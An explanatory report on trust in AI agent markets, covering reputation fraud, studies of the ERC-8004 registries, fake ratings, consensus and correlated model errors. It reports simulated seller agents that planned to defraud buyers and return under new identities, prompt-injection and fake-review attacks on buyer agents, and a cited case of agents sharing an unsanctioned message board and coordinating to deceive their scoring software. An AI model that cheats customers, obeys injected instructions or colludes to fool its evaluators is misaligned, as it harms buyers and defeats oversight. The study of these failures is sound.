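The operator of an AI agent can change the agent's model or instructions between two jobs, much faster than a restaurant can replace its chef, and keep the same key, name and score. The fraud in the labelling deal is such a change. A system could tie the score to a fingerprint of the model and its instructions, and start a new score whenever either changed. But honest suppliers would then lose their reputation with every upgrade, and somebody would still have to prove that the fingerprint matched the software that did the work.

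An agent's owner can also change. A good reputation is worth money to anyone who wants to cheat, and whoever buys an agent's secret key gets its whole record. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes names less informative but not useless. A software agent's name is particularly easy to sell because the seller can simply copy a key to the buyer or, under ERC-8004, transfer the token that serves as the agent's identity.

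A better reputation also gives the supplier more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose score and length of record determine how much business it receives. More business makes honesty more valuable, but it also puts more money within the agent's reach. Suppose the agent handles v dollars, honestly earns a share f of them, and could take a share θ by cheating. Ignoring the future, deposits and the cost of good work, cheating pays when

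(θ − f) × v > the cost of starting again

In the labelling deal, f is 0.1 and θ is 0.5. The extra gain from cheating is $4 on one $10 job, but $400 with 100 such buyers at once. The supplier's future business may have grown just as much, so a busy supplier is not necessarily more likely to cheat. But a fixed price for a new name deters cheating less as the supplier grows.

An agent can also build its reputation on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. For example, 48 honest $10 jobs give it a beta score of 0.98 and a small profit, and it can then use that score to win a $1,000 job. Weighting each rating by the value of the job would help, because $480 of honest work would then be weak evidence for trusting the agent with a $1,000 job. Buyers could also refuse to give an agent a job much larger than any it had done before.

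Some evidence suggests that language models notice these opportunities. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a good product, or $6 by passing off a poor one as good. With endless trade and a permanent ban for cheats, a d of one third would have been enough to keep sellers honest, but the market ran for a limited number of rounds. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, every seller planned to cheat before leaving, and 63% of the answers included a plan to return under a new identity.

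Asking about such plans may have suggested them, so the sellers' actions are better evidence. With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales in an average run were fraudulent, or 13%. Adding deposits reduced this to 3%. In other runs, the sellers could exchange messages and were under financial pressure, and the number of fraudulent sales with ratings alone fell below ten. Because the results changed so much with the set-up, and each condition had only five runs with a single model, the percentages are a poor guide to other markets.

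Human sellers, like software agents, can be tempted to cheat when they are about to leave a market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. A deposit can still deter a supplier who is about to leave.

Even an agent with an honest owner and a long record can fail if somebody manipulates it. One of the buyer's 1,000 documents might contain an instruction to the labelling model to mark everything as an invoice. The buyer can learn little about how the agent would respond from 5,000 good ratings by ordinary customers, because none of them sent it such a document.

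### How agents choose among sellers

A bad record hurts a business only if buyers' agents consider reputation when choosing a supplier. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study how agents choose. Agents acting for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid.

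In the simulated market, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer rarely. Even in the most balanced case, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business selling to these agents would gain more from answering quickly than from doing better work. However, the market had no ratings or repeat trade, so the experiment does not show whether a bad rating would have made the agents wait for another offer.

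Most models also contacted only a few businesses even when the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100. With the longer list, customers got 4% less value for their money from GPT-4o, 44% less from GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% less from Claude Sonnet 4. These agents did not compare suppliers widely without being set up for it, although an agent could in principle compare a hundred suppliers' records in seconds.

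Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. In one version, a restaurant claimed a Michelin listing and a nomination for a famous cooking award. In another, it claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review. In others, it warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants or included text disguised as a system instruction to choose it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although a strongly worded false instruction still worked on Gemini about half the time in the restaurant market. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it invented credentials or reviews. False instructions often led these two models and GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may well do better, but a dishonest supplier can advertise to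 every agent and collect from those that believe it.

The market was also static. No agent learned from earlier deals, so a dishonest restaurant could not get a bad reputation. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents keep their goods and histories over time. It records each item's true condition and the agents' messages and actions, so researchers can trace a bad deal back to what the agents told each other. The design covers five models in three markets, under three sets of instructions.

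Buyers can avoid part of the problem by using conventional code, rather than the language model, to screen suppliers by reputation. The code could fetch a supplier's ratings from the shared record, check who signed them, and remove unsuitable suppliers before the model reads any advertising. An invented review in a product description would then not count as a rating. The code would still accept a false rating signed with a real key, so the buyer also needs a reason to trust the people or agents who hold those keys.

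## What happened when agents got a public reputation registry?

A buyer's code can screen suppliers by their ratings only if it can consult a shared record. ERC-8004, a proposed standard, is meant to provide one on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and researchers have since studied what people put in them.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. Acme Labelling could use this file to advertise its labelling agent. Anyone can confirm that the file belongs to the token, but not that the agent has the abilities described in the file.

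The reputation registry's rules for posting ratings have loosened since the first draft. In that draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that a supplier's agent, on accepting a job, would authorise the buyer's agent to rate it. The blockchain would record only the authorisation, and the buyer would publish the rating in its own file. A later draft on Ethereum's website put the rating itself on the blockchain, as a score from 0 to 100, and still required the supplier's signed authorisation. The deployed contract lets any account post a rating without authorisation, except those of the agent's owner and operators. The rating can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

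The range is wide so that developers can record things like response times in milliseconds or revenue in dollars. The designers probably dropped the authorisation requirement because a dishonest supplier could authorise its own fake customers. They had acknowledged in the later draft that the requirement only partly reduced spam. It also let a supplier take a buyer's money and withhold the authorisation. However, it did stop people who had never hired the supplier from posting bad ratings, and nothing in the deployed contract replaces that protection.

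The validation registry is for checks on particular jobs. The supplier's agent names a validator and submits a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job or check a cryptographic proof, but the standard does not prescribe a method.

ERC-8004 leaves payments, validator rewards and validator penalties to other protocols. It also has no official reputation score. The contract can average an agent's ratings, but whoever requests the average has to list the reviewers to include.

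### Who registered?

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They published the study in June and revised it in October. Their main results were:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
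| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A buyer could have tried to hire only a small share of the 173,473 registered agents. The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row live, but the researchers counted services that the files declared, so the share of working agents may be even lower.

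Some of the empty registrations are probably reservations. An account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Other registrations look mass-produced. 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Registration counts are therefore a poor measure of activity. This also applies to a more recent count: *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports over 550,000 agents on blockchain-based markets in October.

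A second study, *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), found even less activity among the earliest registrations. It examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using records up to 9 April. Only 67 declared a service, and 628 had a rating. Ten wallets owned 51% of the agents, and one client had posted 66% of the ratings. Xiong and colleagues' data also include these agents, but the two studies used different methods and reached similar conclusions. An analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found many inactive agents.

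### Can a buyer rely on the average rating?

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a usable score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few false ratings must not move the average far, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it brings in. They conclude that the average of all ratings meets none of these conditions.

Reviewers do not all use the same scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the tag "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. If one buyer gave the labelling supplier 4 out of 5 and another gave it 86 out of 100, the contract would average them to 45. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Buyers can ask for the average under a single tag, but this does not help when reviewers use different scales under the same tag.

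Scores for the same agent also differ between blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two averages was only 0.05. But nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare and makes the low correlation weaker evidence.

One false rating can move an average to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants an average of τ posts a rating of

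v = (n + 1)τ − nm

If the labelling supplier has nine ratings averaging 60, one rating of 360 (10 × 90 − 9 × 60) would raise its average to 90. One rating can also ruin a good average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Honest ratings offer little protection, since the attacker only has to enter a more extreme number.

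Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the supplier could still post several false ratings. The number it needs is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up, which is 27 ratings of 100 in the example. Most real agents have so few ratings that it takes far less. Under tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain would reach 90 with one extra rating of 100.

It is easier to lower a high average than to raise a low one, because a zero is so far below the high one. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, 171 zeros would bring the average of the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90. Submitting them on Base would cost 46 cents.

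Very few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Reviewers can link a rating to a file with proof of payment or a task number, but the contract does not check the proof. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for traces of payments that reviewers had not mentioned, made through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for individual web requests, usually in a digital dollar called USDC. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made an x402 payment to anyone.

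The other reviewers may still be honest. Some may have paid in another way or used a free service, and a monitoring service can check whether an agent is online without buying anything. But the registry contains little information about how the supplier treated its paying customers.

False ratings are also cheap compared with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past payments are only a rough guide to what a cheat could gain, and most agents had no identifiable payments. In the labelling deal, at d = 0.9, the supplier would stay honest only if a new name cost at least $4.44, but it can give a new name a top rating for about five cents on Ethereum and less than a cent elsewhere.

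### How many of the reviewers are fake?

An account must pay a fee in the blockchain's own currency to post a rating. Xiong and colleagues based the Sybil figures in the table on where each reviewer first got this currency. They grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account, even across different blockchains.

However, strangers can share a first funder. Exchanges often pay out currency to thousands of customers from a single account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they describe no such exclusion for exchanges, or for platforms that cover new users' fees from an ordinary account. The body of the paper calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is more accurate than the abstract's claim that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". The method also misses a cheat who funds each account from a different source, so the true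 share of fake reviewers could be higher or lower than the share flagged.

The payment data add to the uncertainty. The method flagged 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that cite a proof of payment. But 669 of the 770 cite payments that really took place, nearly all through one job platform. At least 612 ratings are therefore both flagged and linked to a real payment. Suppliers may have paid themselves, or reviewers may have cited other people's payments. Some of these reviewers could also be real customers whose funds came from the same source.

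Other evidence of coordination is more convincing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total, and 73% of these gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts never did anything again. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so customers could not have learned from the registry what they offered.

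Coordinated reviewers are not always trying to inflate scores. An automated service that assessed thousands of agents would also use a few accounts, the same tags and similar scores. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the averages without the suspect ratings, for agents that still had other ratings. On Ethereum, the median score fell by 11 points, as expected if those ratings had been inflating it. But it rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base.

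On those two blockchains, the larger effect of ignoring every suspect reviewer was that most of the rated agents had no ratings left. On Base, that was true of 87% of them.

### Who should calculate the score?

ERC-8004's designers never presented the average of all ratings as a measure of trust. In the later draft, they acknowledged that Sybil attacks were possible but argued that the registry's contribution was to publish ratings in a common format. They expected others to build scoring systems on top of it, for example by rating the reviewers. Listing reviewers was optional in that draft, but the current text requires it and warns that an unfiltered average is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

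Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer ratings the designers expected do not exist yet, and that any outside scorer must start from the same ratings, which are cheap to submit and mostly unsupported. Some developers have built their own scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and scores agents on Base from 0 to 100, but its scores help only the buyers who use them.

The designers have a point, because a buyer who knows ten reliable reviewers can list them today, and no number of false ratings from strangers will affect the result. But new buyers, who most need a public record, do not know any reviewers.

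*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which draws on both empirical studies, suggests using such records more modestly, to make specific claims auditable. The registry has had some success by that standard. Xiong and colleagues could find the 80 short-lived accounts on Base because their activity was all public. On a private platform, only the operator could have looked for them.

### Making false ratings harder

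Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004. The simplest is to give every tag a fixed unit and range, which would stop the contract from averaging scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend replacing the average with a median, or with an average that ignores extreme values. A median would limit the effect of a single absurd rating, but it can be easier to manipulate with many plausible ones. If the labelling supplier's nine ratings are all 60, adding one rating of 360 leaves the median at 60. But adding ten ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100, while it would take 27 of them to raise a capped average to 90. Ten ratings cost less than 3 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting each reviewer's influence, but this would not help much if the supplier could open ten accounts.

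Requiring a verified payment for each rating would work well against smears but less well against self-praise. A competitor who wanted to post a bad rating would first have to pay the supplier $10, while a supplier who wanted to praise itself could pay itself from another account and lose only the fees.

A related proposal, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), could supply the evidence of payment. It describes a smart contract that holds the buyer's money until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. A rating could then refer to a completed job, which would be stronger evidence than a payment alone if the evaluator were independent. But a supplier posing as its own customer might also pose as the evaluator.

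Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder or a verified identity. If the limit were based on funders, honest reviewers who bought their currency on the same exchange might have to share one reviewer's influence. Basing it on verified identities would avoid this, but reviewers would have to give up some privacy.

### Limiting the loss

AgentValve assumes that some identities will be fake and limits how much money they can take. Zhang and colleagues apply to payments the idea that a rating limits how much can flow between two agents. Their contract records how much trust, in dollars, each agent extends to others, and a payment goes through only if links with enough unused trust connect the buyer to the supplier.

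Suppose the buyer trusts a second agent for $20, and that agent trusts the labelling supplier for $10. The deal would run as follows:

1. The buyer's software finds the path through the second agent and submits it to the contract.
2. The contract checks the path, pays the supplier $10 and reserves $10 of trust on both links, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $10 from the buyer to the supplier. If the buyer complains, the contract deletes the reserved trust from both links.
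4. If the buyer gives a neutral answer, or none before the deadline, the contract can free the reserved trust without adding a new link.

A cheat can create any number of accounts, but money from honest buyers can reach those accounts only through links from honest agents. With two such links worth $10 each, honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk at once.

A malicious buyer could try to destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. But to get a link into the honest part of the network, it would first have to pay an honest supplier and approve the work. The contract also limits path length. If the maximum is four links, every dollar the malicious buyer pays to honest agents lets it destroy at most $3 of trust between them.

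New suppliers get their first link from a "TrustRoot", a participant assumed to be honest, and pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive. The labelling supplier would have to pay $10 before it could take a $10 job, so it could not profit by using a new name for each fraud. But an honest supplier earning $1 per job would need ten jobs to recover the fee. Other reputation systems also put newcomers at a disadvantage, but this is an expensive way to do it. Someone also has to choose the TrustRoots when the system starts.

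Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. The limit follows from the contract's rules, so this was mainly a test of the code. It cost $0.04 to $0.21 to approve a common payment, which would take 4% to 21% of the supplier's profit on the labelling job.

The protection weakens if buyers do not recognise bad work. If the supplier secretly uses the cheap model and the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved trust and raises the supplier's limit by another $10, so the supplier can continue cheating on a larger scale.

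### Is anyone using the validation registry?

The validation registry could help with this problem, because a validator can check work that the buyer cannot judge. There is little sign so far that anyone uses it for real jobs. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main network of any of the three blockchains up to 13 May. The *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* page in Base's developer documentation lists only the identity and reputation contracts. Liu left validation out of *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), the source of the second study's data, because there were still too few entries to describe.

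In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one project describes a contract that sends validation requests to the project's own dispute system and writes the result to both the validation and reputation registries. A rating from this system would at least be based on a check of the work.

*ERC-8126*, a separate standard by other developers (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), defines how outside providers can check an agent's wallet, web application and smart contract code. These checks could warn the buyer about an insecure supplier, but they would not show which model labelled the 1,000 documents or whether the labels were right.

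## Does agreement among several agents show that an answer is right?

A buyer who cannot judge the supplier's labels could have five other agents label the documents and take a vote. Engineers call this consensus, but they also use the word for how the computers behind a blockchain keep their copies of it identical. This second kind of consensus ensures only that the copies match. If the supplier writes "all 1,000 labels are correct" on the blockchain, every copy will contain that sentence, even if it is false.

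### Keeping one record

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. Engineers now call a member of a system "Byzantine" if it may fail or lie in this way.

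Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He has to obey a loyal commander, and this one may be loyal, so he must attack no matter what Lieutenant 2 reports. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

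A fourth general solves the problem:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders he now knows about, or retreats if there is no majority.

If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision.

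In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so it needs seven to tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues prove that fewer are not enough by having each of three generals simulate a third of a larger group. If 3f members could tolerate f traitors, three generals could use the same method to tolerate one, which is impossible.

Digital signatures remove this limit. A lieutenant cannot forge the commander's signed order, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of it. Loyal members can then reach agreement despite any number of traitors, as long as they can tell when a message is missing. Without signatures, the rule depends on counting the independent members correctly, and a supplier that secretly controls two of the four computers keeping a record already breaks it.

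Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They suggested a majority vote, which a few traitors can swing only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. The vote limits the traitors' influence but does not correct the loyal generals' mistakes. If most of the honest checkers mistake a contract for an invoice, the method will record "invoice".

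### Can language models agree by talking?

Conventional code normally runs consensus procedures. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement through conversation. They put agents in groups of 4, 8 or 16 and gave each one a random number from 0 to 50. The honest agents had to settle on one of their starting numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

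Conventional code could do this in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the smallest number. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, even though there were no traitors and no agent had a reason to prefer any number. Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, and so did Qwen3-14B when its instructions warned that there might be traitors.

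Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, and the group succeeded even less often. The traitors rarely got the group to accept a bad number, but they often stopped it from agreeing before time ran out. They did this even though the rules made them send the same message to everyone, which prevented them from telling different agents different things, as the traitor does in the three generals problem.

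Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. By the 3f + 1 rule, a good enough method should tolerate up to seven traitors. In one set of runs, the agents agreed in six of ten runs with no traitors, three of ten with two traitors and two of ten with four. When Anand and Pappas used conventional code to remove the six highest and six lowest numbers before each agent chose its next one, all 30 runs succeeded.

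The filter worked so well partly because these traitors chose extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor could evade it by choosing numbers within the range of the honest agents' answers. The filter also works only on values that can be ordered, so it can't be used for categories such as "invoice" and "contract".

These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the success rates may be out of date. Even so, a few lines of code can count language models' votes, so there is little reason to let the models negotiate a result.

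### The arithmetic of a vote

The answer with the most votes can be wrong even if the votes are counted correctly. The usual argument that it is probably right comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choose between two answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

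Suppose five checkers each label a document correctly 80% of the time. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

or 94.2%. Now suppose that on half of the documents the five think alike, so that they are all right or all wrong together. On those documents, five checkers are no better than one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is then halfway between 94.2% and 80%, or 87.1%.

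It can also happen that some documents are hard for everyone. Suppose each checker is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the documents but only 40% of the time on the rest, which might be contracts that look like invoices. Each checker's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the majority's accuracy is different again:

| Number of checkers | Independent mistakes | Think alike on half the documents | One-fifth of documents hard for all |
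|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 85.7% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 80% |

In the last column, a large panel does worse than a small one. Adding checkers helps on the easy documents but makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

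Independent checkers have a further advantage when there are many possible labels, because their mistakes would be spread over different wrong labels and the right one could win with two votes out of five. Checkers that share a mistake all vote for the same wrong label.

A common way to measure the damage is to convert a panel of n checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

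Here ρ is the average correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If the checkers' errors are identical on half of the documents and independent on the rest, ρ is 0.5. Five checkers are then worth 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two. This equivalent number is only a rough guide to accuracy, because it does not distinguish between mistakes spread over many documents and mistakes concentrated on a few.

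### How often do models make the same mistake?

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor.

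Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line at either of two angles, and more than one student checked for only one of them.

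Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same task and tested the 48 programs that passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many had used the wrong circle in a geometry calculation, and this mistake appeared across different companies' tools and different programming languages.

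Voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

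Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. It can still mislead a buyer who relies on a vote, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when different companies made them. More accurate checkers make fewer mistakes, but a second checker may be less likely to catch those that remain.

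*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

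The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, though, and an answer marked wrong on those may only have been a minority opinion.

The panel did worse than its best member on Kohli's other two sets of sentences. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for legal questions, where the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. Both comparisons somewhat favor the single model because the researchers picked it after seeing its results on the same questions, while a buyer would have to choose in advance. But the single model costs far less than the panel.

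Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested 28 models on work closer to the buyer's problem. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated how accurate a majority vote could become with unlimited votes if each checker were right 80% of the time. For most pairs of open models from different families, the shared errors they measured would cap the majority's accuracy at a level between 82% and 96%.

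### Would a stricter vote help?

A buyer mainly worried about accepting wrong labels could require four approvals out of five instead of three. If the checkers are independent and 80% accurate, this lowers the probability of approving a wrong label from 5.8% to 0.7%. It also raises the probability of rejecting a correct label from 5.8% to 26%, so the stricter rule makes sense only if accepting a wrong label harms the buyer much more than rejecting a correct one.

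The stricter rule helps much less when the agents make the same errors. If all five agents always give the same label on half of the documents, the stricter rule lowers the probability of approving a wrong label only from 12.9% to 10.3%.

Li and Hai still found it worthwhile to choose the rule according to how serious each kind of mistake is. Compared with simple majorities, this reduced the total loss from mistakes by about 13% even when they treated the models as independent, and by about 16% when they took the shared errors into account.

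### Copies of one model

Agreement among five copies of one model is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the copies have the same training and the same weaknesses. Running them separately removes some random errors, but if the model has learned that every page with a total at the bottom is an invoice, all five copies will make that mistake.

Li and Hai ran each model several times with some randomness in its answers. The underlying correlation between runs of the same model was typically 1.00, the highest possible value, compared with about 0.6 between open models from different families. Taking the majority answer from three runs of one model barely reduced the average loss from mistakes.

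Giving agents different instructions may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to make repeated runs in a mathematics competition more independent by telling some to start with small cases and others to work backwards. The different instructions did not improve the results, and using a more capable model mattered more.

The correlation can be even higher if someone is trying to cheat. The supplier could look for documents that the checkers' model gets wrong, or add a hidden instruction to a file. If the instruction works on one copy, it will probably work on all five, and the buyer will receive a unanimous wrong answer.

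### What happens when the checkers talk?

Even checkers that start out independent can lose that independence by seeing one another's answers. Suppose they vote in turn, each is 80% accurate, and each can see all the earlier votes. If the first two both vote "invoice", a third that would have chosen "contract" is outnumbered two to one, so it can reasonably vote "invoice" as well. Every later checker is in the same position. The final vote may look nearly unanimous, but it rests on the judgement of only two checkers.

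If checkers always follow the evidence in this way, and trust their own judgement when it would break or create a tie, five of them reach the right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for separate votes. With 15 checkers, separate votes are right 99.6% of the time, but checkers who follow the evidence in this way are right only 94.1% of the time, and adding more of them barely improves that.

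Agents running on separate machines do not necessarily reach their judgements independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. According to the report, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had shared an unsanctioned message board, and agents coordinated to deceive the software that scored them.

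Discussion could also improve an answer, because a checker that notices something can tell the others. For 98.4% of the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so a group that could recognise the best argument would have done much better than a vote. But the group would also have to reject persuasive bad arguments. Berdoz and colleagues cite a study by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic in which one deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models' answers. Their own experiment and Anand and Pappas's do not show whether discussion corrects more mistakes than it spreads, because no number in those games was right or wrong.

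A fair test would compare discussion with voting at the same cost. Three rounds of discussion among five agents require 15 answers, so they should be compared with 15 separate votes. If the checkers think alike on half of the documents, increasing the number of votes from five to 15 raises accuracy from 87.1% to 89.8%. To be worth the money, discussion would have to improve accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over five votes, and by somewhat more if reading one another's messages adds to the cost.

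Either method is expensive for the labelling deal. If running the named model costs a checker as much as it costs the supplier, having five checkers label all 1,000 documents would cost $45 for a $10 job. Having them check a random sample of 40 documents would cost $1.80, which is still more than the supplier's profit.

### How to get more independent checkers

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company were only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer than two from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect of being from the same model family after adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect. When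 small models in that study made rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

One possible reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Choosing models with different training data might therefore help more than choosing different brands, but a buyer usually cannot find out what a model was trained on.

A buyer can at least stop one family of models from dominating the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, however many of its models take part. If a panel contains four versions of one model and three unrelated models, the four versions can no longer outvote the other three models. The rule makes no difference when every family has the same number of models.

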